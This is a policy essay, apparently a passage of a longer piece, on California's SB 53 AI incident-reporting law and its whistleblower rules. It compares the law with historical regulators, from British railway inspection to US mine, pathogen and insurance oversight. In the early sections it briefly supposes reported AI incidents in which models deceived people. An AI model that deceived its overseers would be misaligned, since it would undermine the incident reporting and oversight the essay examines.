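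If Cal OES learned of a flaw in a testing environment that several companies use, it might therefore be unable to send them the report that explained it. The EU's AI Act may offer one way around such limits. It allows European regulators to share confidential information with foreign counterparts under suitable confidentiality arrangements, so they might tell American officials about an accident at a Californian company.

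Most lawmakers will rely on the annual summary, which starts in 2027. Cal OES must combine information about the incidents it reviewed and remove the companies' names. Suppose the first summary mentions four incidents, three of which involved deception. A legislator could not tell whether the three came from one company or several, how many times the models had been run, or whether anyone had fixed the problem. With so few frontier developers, even a short description could identify one, which gives officials a reason to remove useful details.

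A summary with no incidents would be even harder to interpret. It might mean that nothing serious had happened, but it could also omit the attack on Hugging Face, which state officials placed below the reporting threshold. The summary would be more informative if Cal OES stated how many reports it had received, how many it had checked, and which questions it could not answer. SB 53 doesn't require this, but it doesn't seem to forbid it.

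### Employees as a check on companies

An employee may know that a company left something out of its report. The Institute for Law & AI emphasises that all employees of a frontier developer, not only those with safety duties, are protected if they tell the authorities they have reasonable cause to believe the company broke SB 53. Accounts of the law often overlook this protection, which would cover an employee who disclosed that the company had failed to report an incident, misled the public about a catastrophic risk, or ignored its own safety framework.

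This does not help much with events that fall outside the law. An engineer who knew about the Hugging Face attack before it became public could have argued that the company had to report it, and a reasonable belief would have been enough even if it was mistaken. But her argument would have relied on a disputed interpretation of the deception category, and few people would want to risk their career on that.

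Under SB 53, employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents also have the right to warn the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. This provision protects them before harm occurs, although the San Francisco Public Press describes SB 53 as offering no such protection. However, it covers only dangers on the law's catastrophic scale. The federal aviation, car and railway laws that the Public Press compared with SB 53 protect any employee or contractor who reports any safety hazard.

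The omission of contractors is particularly important because AI companies often hire them to search for dangerous behaviour in models, so they may see problems before permanent staff do. Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* adds that external auditors lack protection. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that companies had worried about unfair publicity and disclosure of trade secrets. Both can do real harm, but that is a better reason to limit who receives a disclosure than to exclude people who know about a danger.

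The penalty for retaliation is also weak. The state's labour commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, equal to 0.002% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. An employee can also sue for damages and a court order, which is probably a stronger deterrent. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argue that the state could make up for much of the law's weakness by interpreting it generously. The easiest part to interpret this way is the definition of who has responsibility for safety, which might cover a handful of people or most of the security staff.

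Companies send their incident reports to Cal OES, while the special protection for safety staff covers disclosures to the attorney general. If a company leaves something out of its report, the omission may be noticed only when somebody compares the two offices' files. The law permits the offices to share these reports but does not require it. If an employee reveals a dangerous but lawful practice, neither office has a clear power to make the company change its behaviour.

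### Proposals to investigate and share

LawAI has proposed giving Cal OES investigative powers it lacks. The office could demand records and testimony, direct a developer to answer particular questions, examine the systems with outside experts, and publish its findings. Developers would have to preserve evidence of an incident for five years. The state's Department of Justice already has some general investigative powers, but officials could use the new ones without treating each incident as a suspected violation.

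The proposal would also replace the summaries about internal use with quarterly reports on every category of catastrophic risk, including risks from automated AI research. A developer would have 24 hours to tell the state if a risk substantially exceeded the level in its last report. Cal OES could send confidential alerts to companies with the same vulnerability, exchange reports with federal and state agencies under equivalent protections, and publish anonymised findings without waiting for the annual summary. Under these rules, a report of the irregular activity that OpenAI detected in May 2026 could have led Cal OES to ask for the logs and warn other developers.

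CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November protecting contractors and former employees who disclose dangers, and shortening the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. The panel also recommended making developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. That figure would help officials measure exposure to one of the risks they understand least.

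Under a California proposal, independent auditors would test AI models throughout their development. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays a report by Anadolu Agency, says the auditors would have to give state regulators their unredacted findings. The state could license the auditors and perhaps assign them to companies. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told legislators that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, so their findings could be more trustworthy if the state assigned them.

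The panel would also require Cal OES to investigate after any emergency shutdown order, UA.News reported. But the state would issue such an order when a company had refused to contain a dangerous model, so this requirement alone would not cover incidents that companies contained voluntarily. LawAI's version is better in this respect because it would let officials investigate cooperative companies too, which they will often need to do to learn what happened.

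## Reporting powers that grew into control

The fourth premise of the foothold argument is that lawmakers will add stronger powers if the reports show a need. Four older systems of oversight, one British and three American, began mainly with information powers and later gained the power to stop what a company or laboratory was doing. These cases can help determine whether the powers were strengthened because of what officials had learned or because of disasters that would have produced new laws anyway. They can't show how often weak laws are strengthened, because they don't include any laws that stayed weak.

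The table gives the year of the law that created each level of power.

| Level of power | British railways | US coal mines | US corporations | US laboratory pathogens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Know who they are | 1840 | No register at first, but access to coal mines from 1941 | No register | 1996 for laboratories that transfer pathogens; 2002 for all that hold them |
| 2. Receive disclosures and reports | 1840 | 1941 | 1903 on demand; regular reports from 1914 | 1996 for transfers; 2002 for thefts, losses and releases |
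| 3. Compel and check information | 1840 | 1941 | 1903 | 1996 for registered laboratories; 2002 for all holders |
| 4. Set binding standards | 1842 in effect for new lines; 1889 for existing ones | 1952 against major disasters; 1969 generally | 1914, as a general ban on unfair competition | 1996 for transfers; 2002 for possession |
| 5. Approve, refuse or stop | 1842, for the opening of new passenger lines | 1952, mainly for imminent danger | 1914, for unfair methods of competition | 1996 for transfers; 2002 for possession |

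### British railways, 1840 to 1889

The UK's *Railway Regulation Act 1840* required railway companies to give the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for commerce, a month's notice before opening a line. The Board could order companies to report every accident that injured someone, and a company officer who wilfully made a false return committed a crime. The Board could also send inspectors to examine the track, stations and engines. It could not appoint anyone as an inspector who had been a railway director or held a paid post in a railway company within the past year.

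The Railway Inspectorate, as this group became known, therefore had the right to check information, a right Cal OES still lacks. The returns also had to show how many passengers and how much freight each railway carried, so the Board had a measure of exposure from the start. The Board could veto bye-laws that companies imposed on the public, but could not tell a company how to run its trains.

The early returns were useful but incomplete. Figures reproduced on The Peel Web show 29 accidents in 1841 from causes beyond the passengers' control, with 24 deaths. There had been 28 such accidents in the last five months of 1840, so the railways seemed to be getting safer for the public. The same return listed 28 deaths among railway workers, with a note that the Board had not asked companies about accidents that endangered only their staff. The Board of Trade's *Report upon the Accidents which have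 occurred on Railways* for 1856 gave a fuller count. Of the 281 people killed that year, 142 worked on the railways and only 27 were passengers.

The UK Parliament added the first substantive power after two years. The *Railway Regulation Act 1842* let the Board postpone the opening of a new passenger line if an inspector reported that it would be dangerous. Each postponement lasted up to a month, and the Board could renew it until satisfied. This power soon worked as a way to set standards, because before it could open its line, a company had to meet whatever requirements the inspectors applied.

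The 1842 act also extended companies' reporting duties. Companies had 48 hours to report an accident that seriously injured a member of the public, and the Board could demand returns of serious accidents in which nobody was hurt. Those returns could not be used as evidence in court, which removed one reason for a company to withhold information.

The exact reason for the postponement power is unclear, but the act contains some evidence that experience under the earlier law mattered. Several of its clauses begin with what "Experience has shown". One reversed an older rule about level crossings because keeping the gates closed across the road had proved safer than keeping them closed across the railway. Supporters of a foothold hope for much the same process, in which lawmakers correct a law once they know more.

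The next stage was much slower. In the *Regulation of Railways Act, 1871* (Irish Statute Book), Parliament let inspectors investigate accidents but forbade them to exercise "any powers of interference in the affairs of any company". Reportable accidents included any collision involving a passenger train, any derailment of one, and any accident of a kind likely to cause death or injury, even if it caused neither. California's list of reportable AI incidents is narrower.

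Further acts in 1873 and 1878 required companies to report how far they had adopted three safety measures, but did not require them to adopt any. The block system keeps a train out of a section of track until the previous train has left it. Interlocking prevents a signalman from setting the points and signals in dangerous combinations. Continuous brakes work along the whole train from a single control, and the automatic kind also come on by themselves if the train breaks apart.

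Some of the answers were false. In 1886 the MP Francis Channing, whose speech appears in Hansard's *Bill 97 Second Reading*, called the returns "untrustworthy". The single-track Somerset and Dorset Railway had reported that it used the block system, but a fatal accident that February revealed that an official in Bath had been arranging by telegraph where trains should pass. Channing also complained that inspectors' recommendations had no legal force. The North British Railway had ignored repeated warnings to adopt the block system on its branch lines in Fife, and more people had died there as a result.

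The Board did find an indirect way to press companies. When a railway asked Parliament for new powers, the Board sometimes delayed the bill until the company agreed to improve safety on its older lines. Channing thought this useful but preferred an open legal power to "stratagem and obstruction". The tactic resembles what Mahoney and Thelen call conversion.

By then, people had been calling for a stronger law for years. In 1877 a royal commission recommended wider powers for the Board, and the Board sent companies a circular describing the brakes they ought to fit. Joseph Chamberlain introduced a bill in 1884 and Channing another in 1886, but neither became law. The companies were well represented in Parliament, where railway directors held between 106 and 132 of about 640 seats in the Commons from 1868 to 1879. The companies had also done a good deal voluntarily, which let them argue that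 compulsion was unnecessary.

Voluntary progress had left large gaps. According to figures the government confirmed in Hansard in June 1889, 18% of the rolling stock on English lines had no continuous brake, and another 22% had brakes that did not meet the Board's 1877 conditions. In Scotland, 40% of the rolling stock had no continuous brake.

The government confirmed those figures six days after the Armagh rail disaster, which changed the law. On 12 June 1889, a train carrying a Sunday school excursion stalled on a hill outside Armagh in Ireland. Railway staff divided it so that the engine could take it over the top in two parts. The rear ten vehicles rolled about a mile and a half back down the hill and hit the next train. The collision killed 80 people. The official report, reproduced in Sinton Family Trees' *Armagh Train Disaster on 12th June 1889* (2002), had counted 78 deaths by 8 July.

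Major-General Charles Hutchinson, the inspector who wrote the report, concluded that an automatic brake would almost certainly have prevented the collision. The excursion train's continuous brake was not automatic, so it did not hold the rear vehicles once they were separated from the engine. He also found that the block system would have made the collision less violent. The Board already required that system on new lines, but this line had opened in 1864, before the requirement existed. According to a Hansard record of a question that July, the company used the block system on 23 of its 518 miles of track.

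The UK's *Regulation of Railways Act 1889* became law on 30 August, 79 days after the collision. It let the Board order any company to adopt the block system, interlocking and automatic continuous brakes on passenger lines and trains. Before issuing an order, the Board had to consider the traffic on the line and hear the company. If a company disobeyed, the Board could apply to the Railway and Canal Commission to enforce the order. The act also gave companies a new duty to report how often staff responsible for safety worked excessive hours.

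The inspectors clearly shaped this law. It required brakes that acted instantly, applied themselves if the system failed, and worked on every vehicle, which were essentially the main conditions of the 1877 circular. Hansard records that when Sir Michael Hicks Beach, the minister in charge, defended the bill, he cited Armagh but also went through the inspectors' findings on the accidents of 1888, naming several that better brakes or signalling might have prevented.

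But the inspectors had been saying the same things for twelve years without getting the law they wanted. What happened to another proposal suggests how much Armagh mattered. Hicks Beach's first bill of 1889 would also have required safer couplings between goods wagons, because workers who went between the wagons to join them were often crushed. Inspectors had documented this danger too. After objections, he told the Commons in July, according to Hansard, that he would drop the coupling clauses because the bill could not pass if anyone really opposed it. The measures connected with Armagh became law that summer, but Parliament did not give the Board general powers over dangers to railway staff until 1900.

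This test is imperfect because several supporters of the coupling clause thought it too stringent, and the owners of private wagons fought it. But the Board had ample evidence about both dangers, and only one of them had caused a terrible disaster.

Historians disagree about how much officials contributed to the growth of Victorian government. MacDonagh (1958), in *The Nineteenth-Century Revolution in Government*, described an administrative revolution in which officials appointed under a weak first law discovered its faults and pressed for a better one. *British Government Inspection, 1832–1875* (1982) quotes his view that appointing inspectors was a step of "immense, if unforeseen, consequences". It also quotes Henry Parris, a railway historian who disagreed with MacDonagh about much else but accepted that inspectors played a leading part in legislation, including "the development of their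 own powers". But it also cites D. G. Paz, whose work on education questioned the importance of civil servants as policymakers.

Britain's present rail regulator, ORR, gives accidents a larger role in its account of its own history, writing that the industry had to learn from tragedy and that inspection then guided legislation. This seems about right for the act of 1889. Parliament acted that summer because of the Armagh accident, and it chose those particular brakes because of the inspectors' work. Without the inspectors, Parliament might still have passed a law, but probably a less precise one.

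After the law passed, the Board still had to enforce it. In June 1891 an MP asked whether the company that had run the Armagh trains was meeting the Board's requirements, and Hansard records that the Board had by then issued the company an order under the new act.

### The US Bureau of Mines, 1910 to 1969

Coal mining killed more than 3,200 Americans in 1907. An explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed 362 of them on 6 December, and another at the Darr mine in Pennsylvania killed 239 less than two weeks later. In November 1909 a fire at Cherry, Illinois, killed 259. The following May, Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study such accidents and how to prevent them.

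The Bureau had much weaker powers than the British Railway Inspectorate had received seventy years earlier. The act of 1910 expressly denied the Bureau's staff any authority to inspect or supervise mines in the states. State governments had their own inspectors and regarded mine safety as their responsibility. Federal engineers could enter a mine only with the owner's permission.

The Bureau of Mines still learned a good deal by running experiments. Many operators doubted that coal dust could explode without gas. The Bureau set off explosions in its experimental mine near Pittsburgh and showed that dust alone could carry a blast through the tunnels. It also found that a coating of powdered limestone could stop the blast from spreading. Bommasani and colleagues hope tests and simulations can provide this sort of evidence for AI. Operators could now make their mines safer without waiting for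 another explosion, but limestone cost money, and an operator who ignored the advice could undercut one who followed it.

Three explosions in 1940 killed 226 miners, at Bartley in West Virginia, Willow Grove in Ohio and Sonman in Pennsylvania. In May 1941 Congress gave the Bureau of Mines the right to enter and inspect coal mines and to require information about accidents. Inspectors could publish their findings but could not order a mine to correct anything. The law was also possible because the Supreme Court had been taking a broader view of Congress's power over interstate commerce since 1937, which made federal inspection easier to defend than it would have been in 1910.

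The right of entry let the Bureau find out which mines were dangerous, but this did not always help the miners. From 1942 federal inspectors repeatedly reported heavy coal dust and other hazards at the Centralia No. 5 mine in Illinois, and the state's inspector gave similar warnings. In 1946 miners wrote to the governor asking him to save their lives. An explosion at the mine killed 111 men on 25 March 1947.

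The federal government was formally in charge of the mine at the time, having seized the country's soft-coal mines during a strike the year before. It had also agreed with the miners' union on a safety code drawn up by the Bureau. After the explosion, Congress passed a law that August asking mine operators and state agencies to report whether mines were following the code. The law gave the Bureau no power to enforce the code, and it expired after a year. This fits poorly with the fourth premise, because lawmakers responded with another reporting duty even though the reports had revealed a serious danger and a disaster had confirmed it.

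The next disaster had more effect. On 21 December 1951 an explosion at the Orient No. 2 mine in West Frankfort, Illinois, killed 119 men. In July 1952 Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Safety Act, which let federal inspectors order miners out of a mine in imminent danger. The act also set binding rules to prevent explosions, fires and a few other causes of major disasters, and an operator who failed to correct a violation could face a closure order. Binding federal standards began in 1952, although accounts often date them from 1969.

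The 1952 standards were narrow, however. Mines with fewer than 15 underground workers were exempt until Congress extended the law to them in 1966. Operators faced a financial penalty for defying a closure order or keeping inspectors out, but not for breaking a safety rule. President Truman signed the act but complained that it did little about ordinary accidents. Such accidents caused most mining deaths, usually one or two at a time. Even in 1940, the three big explosions accounted for only about a sixth of the roughly 1,400 deaths in coal mines.

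After an explosion at Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners on 20 November 1968, Congress passed the Federal Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, which was signed on 30 December 1969. The act set much broader standards than before, required at least four inspections a year of every underground coal mine, and made operators liable to fines for any violation. It also limited the coal dust in the air miners breathed. That limit was less a response to Farmington than to a strike in early 1969 by thousands of West Virginia miners over black lung, the disease the dust causes.

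In this case, disasters explain the timing of the laws quite well. The laws of 1910, 1941, 1952 and 1969 each followed a major disaster within little more than a year. In the long intervals between laws, the Bureau knew how to prevent many explosions, but Congress left operators free to ignore the Bureau's advice.

The Bureau's contribution is easier to find in the contents of the laws. The rules on limestone dust, explosives and ventilation were based on decades of experiments, and the code of 1946 had already turned much of that knowledge into practical requirements. After 1941 the Bureau also had inspectors who knew the mines. Without this knowledge and staff, Congress could still have passed a safety law after Orient or Farmington, but it would have had to work out the rules and find people to enforce them. The limit on breathable dust is an exception, because doctors, British research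 and the miners did more to bring it about than the Bureau, which had mostly concentrated on explosions.

The act of 1910 did not bring strong powers quickly, as a law of that kind took another fifty-nine years. The weakness of the first act does not explain all of the delay, since a stronger bill would also have faced the states' claims and the operators' opposition.

### The US Bureau of Corporations, 1903 to 1914

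The Bureau of Corporations is the only one of the four cases in which a physical disaster played no part. President Theodore Roosevelt believed that publicity should be the first federal remedy for the abuses of the trusts, the huge companies that dominated industries such as oil and tobacco. Congress created the Bureau in February 1903. It could investigate most companies that traded between states, summon witnesses and demand documents. It did not cover railways because another federal commission already dealt with them. The Bureau reported to the president, who decided what to publish, and it could not order a company to change its behaviour.

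In his first annual report, in 1904, James Garfield, the first commissioner of the Bureau of Corporations, proposed that large companies should need a federal licence to trade between states. Congress never adopted the idea, which shows that an agency can have strong information powers, recommend a reform based on what it learns, and still be refused.

The Bureau also found early on that gathering information could conflict with punishing offenders. It investigated the big meatpackers and published a report in 1905. When the government prosecuted them, a judge ruled in March 1906 that the individual packers could not be tried, because they had given the Bureau information and the law protected those who did so. Newspapers called this an "immunity bath". That June, Congress limited the protection to people who testified under oath in response to a summons. A safe harbour for AI companies that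 report incidents could also block prosecutions if legislators drafted it loosely.

The investigation of Standard Oil was more successful. A report in May 1906 described how secret railway rates had given the company an advantage over its competitors. Congress was already debating the Hepburn Act and passed it the next month. The act strengthened federal control of railway rates and extended that control to oil pipelines. In November the government sued to break up Standard Oil, relying partly on evidence the Bureau had collected. The Supreme Court upheld the break-up in May 1911.

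That judgment also helped end the Bureau. The Court held that antitrust law prohibited only unreasonable restraints of trade. Businesses complained that they could not know in advance what a judge would find unreasonable, while critics of the trusts feared that judges would permit too much. Control of the trusts became a main issue in the 1912 presidential election. Roosevelt, running for a new party, wanted a powerful commission to supervise large companies. Woodrow Wilson defeated him, but in January 1914 he also asked Congress for a commission.

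President Wilson did not at first ask for a strong trade commission. The bill that the House of Representatives passed in June 1914 would have created a commission that mostly investigated companies and published its findings, rather like the existing Bureau of Corporations. Wilson then accepted a proposal, drafted by the lawyer George Rublee, to let the commission prohibit "unfair methods of competition". The Senate included this in its version, and the Federal Trade Commission Act became law on 26 September 1914. The Commission could order a company to stop an unfair practice, but had to go to court if the company refused. It could also require companies to file regular reports.

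When the Commission opened in March 1915, it took over the Bureau's staff and records, and the Bureau's last commissioner, Joseph Davies, became the Commission's first chairman. The law had replaced the weak Bureau instead of strengthening it, but the Commission kept much of the Bureau's knowledge.

The Bureau's influence on the new powers is hard to separate from other causes. Its report on Standard Oil had clear effects in 1906, but in 1914 the Supreme Court's judgment and Wilson's change of mind mattered more directly than any particular investigation. The historian Gabriel Kolko argued that leading businessmen wanted federal regulation in these years because it promised stability and protection from harsher state laws. If he was right, the businesses that the Commission would regulate did much to bring it about, and the Bureau's discoveries mattered less.

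Kolko's argument probably explains the support for a commission better than it explains the commission's power to prohibit unfair methods, since many businesses had mainly hoped for advice on what was legal. The Bureau's eleven years of investigations also made the idea of a permanent federal body familiar. This is stronger evidence that an investigative agency can make it easier to create a more powerful one than that its reports compelled Congress to act.

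### US controls on dangerous pathogens, 1996 to 2002

Federal rules on the most dangerous laboratory pathogens began with a fraud case. In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to a white supremacist group, ordered plague bacteria by post from a culture collection in Maryland. Having the bacteria was not a crime, but prosecutors could charge him with fraud because he had misrepresented himself to the supplier.

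Congress addressed transfers the next year in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, which became law in April 1996 and was largely a response to the bombing of a federal building in Oklahoma City. One section required the health department to list the most dangerous biological agents and control their transfer. From April 1997, a laboratory that wanted to send or receive a listed agent had to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and document each transfer.

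This select agent program was stronger than a plain reporting law, because laboratories had to meet biosafety standards and the CDC could inspect them or refuse to register them. But its coverage was limited, and a laboratory that had kept anthrax in its freezer for years without sending it anywhere did not have to tell the government. Later changes therefore mainly extended existing powers to more laboratories, rather than adding control to a reporting law.

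A reporting system can reveal gaps in its own coverage. The CDC knew which laboratories had registered, and everyone could see that the list left out those that merely possessed a pathogen. Officials understood this gap fairly early. In 1999 the Justice Department asked Congress to make it a crime to possess such agents without a legitimate purpose, but no law followed before 2001.

In September and October 2001, letters containing anthrax spores reached news organisations and two senators' offices. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators wanted to know which laboratories held the bacterium, but no complete federal list existed.

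The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime to possess biological agents in some circumstances and barred certain people from handling listed agents. In June 2002 the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act required every laboratory that possessed a listed agent to register, unless an exemption applied. Laboratories also had to follow security rules, submit staff with access to the agents for government screening, and report thefts, losses and accidental releases. The 2002 act also extended controls to pathogens that threaten crops and livestock, under the Department of Agriculture.

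Congress would very likely have passed a law on possession after the anthrax letters even if the 1996 program had never existed. The letters came weeks after the attacks of 11 September, when Congress was passing security measures that would have struggled to pass in an ordinary year. The earlier program made it easier to write a detailed law within eight months of the letters, because it already had a list of dangerous agents, a registration system and staff who had dealt with laboratories, and officials had already identified its main omission.

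The new register might not have prevented the attack. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, had sent the letters. He died in 2008, before any trial, and in 2011 a National Academies committee found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores had come from. If the FBI was right, a list of every laboratory with anthrax would have included his, but he already had permission to work there.

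## Reporting powers that stayed weak

Many reporting laws never lead to anything stronger, and a fair test of the fourth premise has to include them. Five American cases, the oldest from 1869 and the newest from 2010, show how this can happen. Like the successes, they are not a random sample. Some of these powers seem to have changed companies' behaviour even though they never grew, which makes it less clear what "weak" means.

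### The Federal Insurance Office

American states regulate insurance, and before 2010 no federal body monitored the whole industry. The near-collapse of the insurer AIG in 2008, which led to a huge federal bailout, made this seem a serious gap. In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress created the Federal Insurance Office (FIO) within the Treasury. Title 31 of the U.S. Code lets the office require insurers to submit data on most kinds of insurance, but not on health, crop or most long-term care insurance. If an insurer refuses, the director can issue a subpoena and ask a court to enforce it, which is a level 3 power that Cal OES lacks.

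But the statute makes the power slow to use. Before asking a company for data, the office must check whether a state regulator, a federal agency or a public source could supply it in time, and if so, get it from that source. To issue a subpoena, the office must also find in writing that it needs the data. The statute denies the office any general authority to supervise or regulate insurers. NAMIC, the insurers' trade group, writes in *Federal Insurance Office* that it worked with congressional leaders to obtain these limits.

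The office's most important findings concern home insurance. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Homeowners Insurance Costs Rising, Availability Declining as Climate-Related Events Take Their Toll* announced them in January 2025, as wildfires burned in Los Angeles. The data covered more than 330 insurers and an average of 49 million policies a year from 2018 to 2022. Homeowners in the fifth of ZIP codes with the highest expected losses from climate-related disasters paid an average of $2,321 a year, 82% more than those in the lowest fifth. Insurers also declined to renew policies in the highest fifth about 80% more often.

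The office had planned to collect these data itself and finalised its request in November 2023. But in March 2024 it agreed instead to take an anonymised subset of data that the state regulators were collecting, which Public Citizen, a consumer group, called a surprise reversal. According to United Policyholders' *Treasury halts plan to seek property insurers’ climate data*, a Treasury official said the office would get more data from more of the market this way. That was probably true, but the arrangement left the states in control. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the state regulators' joint body, told members of Congress in a letter (NAIC (2024)) that the states still owned the data and that the federal office would receive only certain aggregated information.

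Some of those members had urged the office to use its subpoena power against states that did not take part, according to a letter published by Rep. Mike Levin's office. That power does not seem to cover states, since the statute applies it to data requested from insurers and their affiliates.

Attempts to give the office more authority have mostly failed. Its first director, Michael McRaith, wanted to keep state regulation but add federal standards in selected areas (Bailey 2025, *What's next for the Federal Insurance Office?*). Congress had ordered the office to study how to modernise insurance regulation. An insurance agents' association urged Congress to defund the study, calling it a "Trojan horse" for federal expansion (ProgramBusiness, *PIA National Calls on Congress to Defund Federal Insurance Office Study*). The study appeared in December 2013 and recommended a limited federal role,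 but Congress didn't make the office a regulator.

The office has an indirect route to control, since it can recommend that a council of financial regulators place a large insurer under the Federal Reserve's supervision. Bailey notes that the office took part in the process that led the council to designate AIG, Prudential and MetLife for this supervision. All three designations have since ended.

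Most bills about the Federal Insurance Office now aim to shrink or close it. The U.S. Senate's *Insurance Data Protection Act* (2025) would repeal its subpoena power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *McCarran-Ferguson Restoration Act* (2026) would replace it with a single insurance representative. A major insurance trade group supports that plan, according to CollisionWeek's *Lawmakers Introduce Bill to Replace Federal Insurance Office* (2026). Another bill, announced in August, would abolish the office entirely, according to *Blackburn, Colleagues Introduce Bill to Restore State Authority Over Insurance* (2026), from Sen. Marsha Blackburn's office. Sen. Ted Cruz had introduced the same measure in 2019, 2021 and 2023.

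The Federal Insurance Office was still operating in June 2026, when it published its *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026), using data collected as recently as that year. On home insurance, it can do little more than publish and persuade. Its *Annual Report on the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes a discussion it held in May 2025 with insurers, regulators and consumer groups about lowering costs. Meanwhile, the states have been preparing to collect their own data regularly, according to Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update*. The clearest result of the federal effort may therefore be better information for the regulators who already had power.

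The office failed to grow mainly because any new federal power would have come at the expense of fifty existing regulators. Douglas Heller of the Consumer Federation of America told Bailey that it was largely a turf battle and that insurers preferred the states because they had more influence there. Jon Godfread, the state commissioners' president, saw an office "looking for a mission". The findings did not settle this argument. High premiums in dangerous places are a serious problem for homeowners, but they may reflect the danger accurately, and it's not obvious that a federal regulator would handle them better than a state one.

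### Dietary supplements

American law treats vitamins, herbal extracts and other dietary supplements more like food than medicine. Under a 1994 act, a company can sell a supplement without first proving to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it is safe and effective, although it has to notify the agency about some new ingredients. The FDA can take a dangerous supplement off the market, but the agency has to prove the danger, usually after people have been taking the product for some time.

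The push for compulsory reporting began with ephedra, a herbal stimulant in weight-loss pills. Metabolife, a leading seller, had received thousands of complaints from customers, some about heart attacks and strokes, before it gave them to the FDA in 2002. The agency banned ephedra supplements in 2004, before Congress passed the reporting law in December 2006.

Since December 2007, federal law has given the company named on a supplement's label 15 business days to report any serious adverse event it learns about, such as a death, a hospital stay or a birth defect. The company must also keep records of milder events for six years and let the FDA inspect them. Reports roughly tripled at first, from 298 in the first ten months of 2007 to 948 in the same months of 2008, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Companies sent 596 of the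 948 because the law required it. From 2008 to 2011 the FDA received 6,307 reports, about 1,600 a year. It received more than 2,000 in 2023, according to NutraIngredients' *Sen. Durbin reintroduces Dietary Supplement Listing Act again* (2026).

These numbers probably reflect only a small part of the harm. Andrew Geller and colleagues estimated in *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (2015) that supplements sent about 23,000 Americans a year to emergency departments. Companies never hear about many of those cases, and some are not serious enough to report, so the difference does not prove that companies are breaking the law, but it does mean that the FDA learns about most injuries some other way or not at all.

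In 2013, doctors in Hawaii noticed that several patients with severe liver damage had taken the same supplement, OxyElite Pro. Investigators eventually linked it to 97 cases, three liver transplants and one death. The FDA warned the manufacturer that it could order a recall, and the company withdrew the product. Congress had created that recall power only two years earlier, in a general food safety law it passed because of several outbreaks of food poisoning, not because of the supplement reports.

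The FDA therefore has powers at levels 2, 3 and 5 but lacks part of level 1. Supplement makers have to register their factories but not their products. Nutritional Outlook (2026) reports FDA estimates that the number of products grew from 4,000 in 1994 to more than 100,000. An official who receives ten reports about one brand may have no reliable way to know how many people take it. NHTSA had the same problem of exposure with its crash reports.

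Senator Dick Durbin has repeatedly tried to create a product register. The current proposal would require companies to give the FDA each product's name, ingredients, label and health claims, and the agency would build a database within two years (NutraIngredients' *Dietary Supplement Listing Bill introduced in the House* (2026)). The exact make-up of proprietary blends would stay confidential. An unlisted product would count as misbranded, which makes its sale unlawful.

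The register came closest to passing in 2022, when a Senate committee included it in a larger FDA bill. Citeline's *No Longer Draft, Senate Mandatory Supplement Registration Bill Gets Flood Of Opposition* reported that even some supporters of a register objected to the penalty, because it would have let the FDA stop sales of a properly made and labelled product over late or incomplete paperwork. Congress left the register out of the final law, and another attempt failed in 2024. Durbin reintroduced the bill in January 2026, and Representative Maxine Dexter introduced a House version in April, almost twenty years after the reporting act.

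The industry is divided over the bill. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, has supported a register for more than a decade, as its *CRN-Backed Product Listing Proposal Reintroduced* (2026) notes. Other companies expect higher costs and a more powerful FDA, according to WholeFoods Magazine's *Industry Reacts to Dietary Supplement Listing Act of 2026*. NutraIngredients' *Senator Durbin’s mandatory listing proposal is anti-MAHA—not pro-health* (2026), an opinion piece addressed to the "Make America Healthy Again" movement, calls the bill a "Trojan horse" that would rewrite how the country regulates supplements.

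The insurance agents had used the same phrase. Opponents can recognise a first step as easily as supporters can, and they may fight a modest duty because of what they expect to follow it. A bill's modesty then helps it less than the first premise suggests, and may help even less if supporters advertise the bill as a first step.

### Data breaches

In April 2002 hackers broke into a California payroll database that held the personal details of about 265,000 state employees, including legislators. The employees did not find out for weeks. Later that year the legislature passed SB 1386, which took effect in July 2003. The law required businesses and agencies to tell Californians if someone obtained certain unencrypted data about them without permission, such as a name together with a Social Security number. It did not require the business or agency to report the breach to a regulator or to protect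 the data in any particular way.

The best-known early disclosure under California's breach-notification law came in 2005. ChoicePoint, a company that collected and sold personal records, told about 35,000 Californians that criminals posing as legitimate businesses had bought their information. It did not initially tell people elsewhere, because no other state required it to. After other states' attorneys general protested, it notified about 110,000 more people. More than 20 states passed notification laws that year. Alabama and South Dakota were the last states to pass them, in 2018.

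Congress never turned these laws into one federal statute. Senators proposed a national duty as early as 2003, and the House of Representatives passed a bill in December 2009, but it died in the Senate. Later attempts failed too, even after a breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed the records of about 147 million people in 2017. Businesses wanted a federal law that would replace the state ones, while many consumer groups and state officials did not want to trade strong state laws for a weaker national one. Committees also competed for control of the subject. Each new state law strengthened the case for a single rule but gave a federal bill more to displace. (Congress and federal agencies did create separate notification rules for some areas, such as health records.)

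Congress did not strengthen the breach laws, but states added duties to *protect* data, which are level 4 powers. In 2004 California required businesses to maintain reasonable security for personal information. Massachusetts went much further with regulations that took effect in 2010, requiring a written security programme and encryption of personal data on laptops. About half the states eventually adopted some general duty of this kind for private companies.

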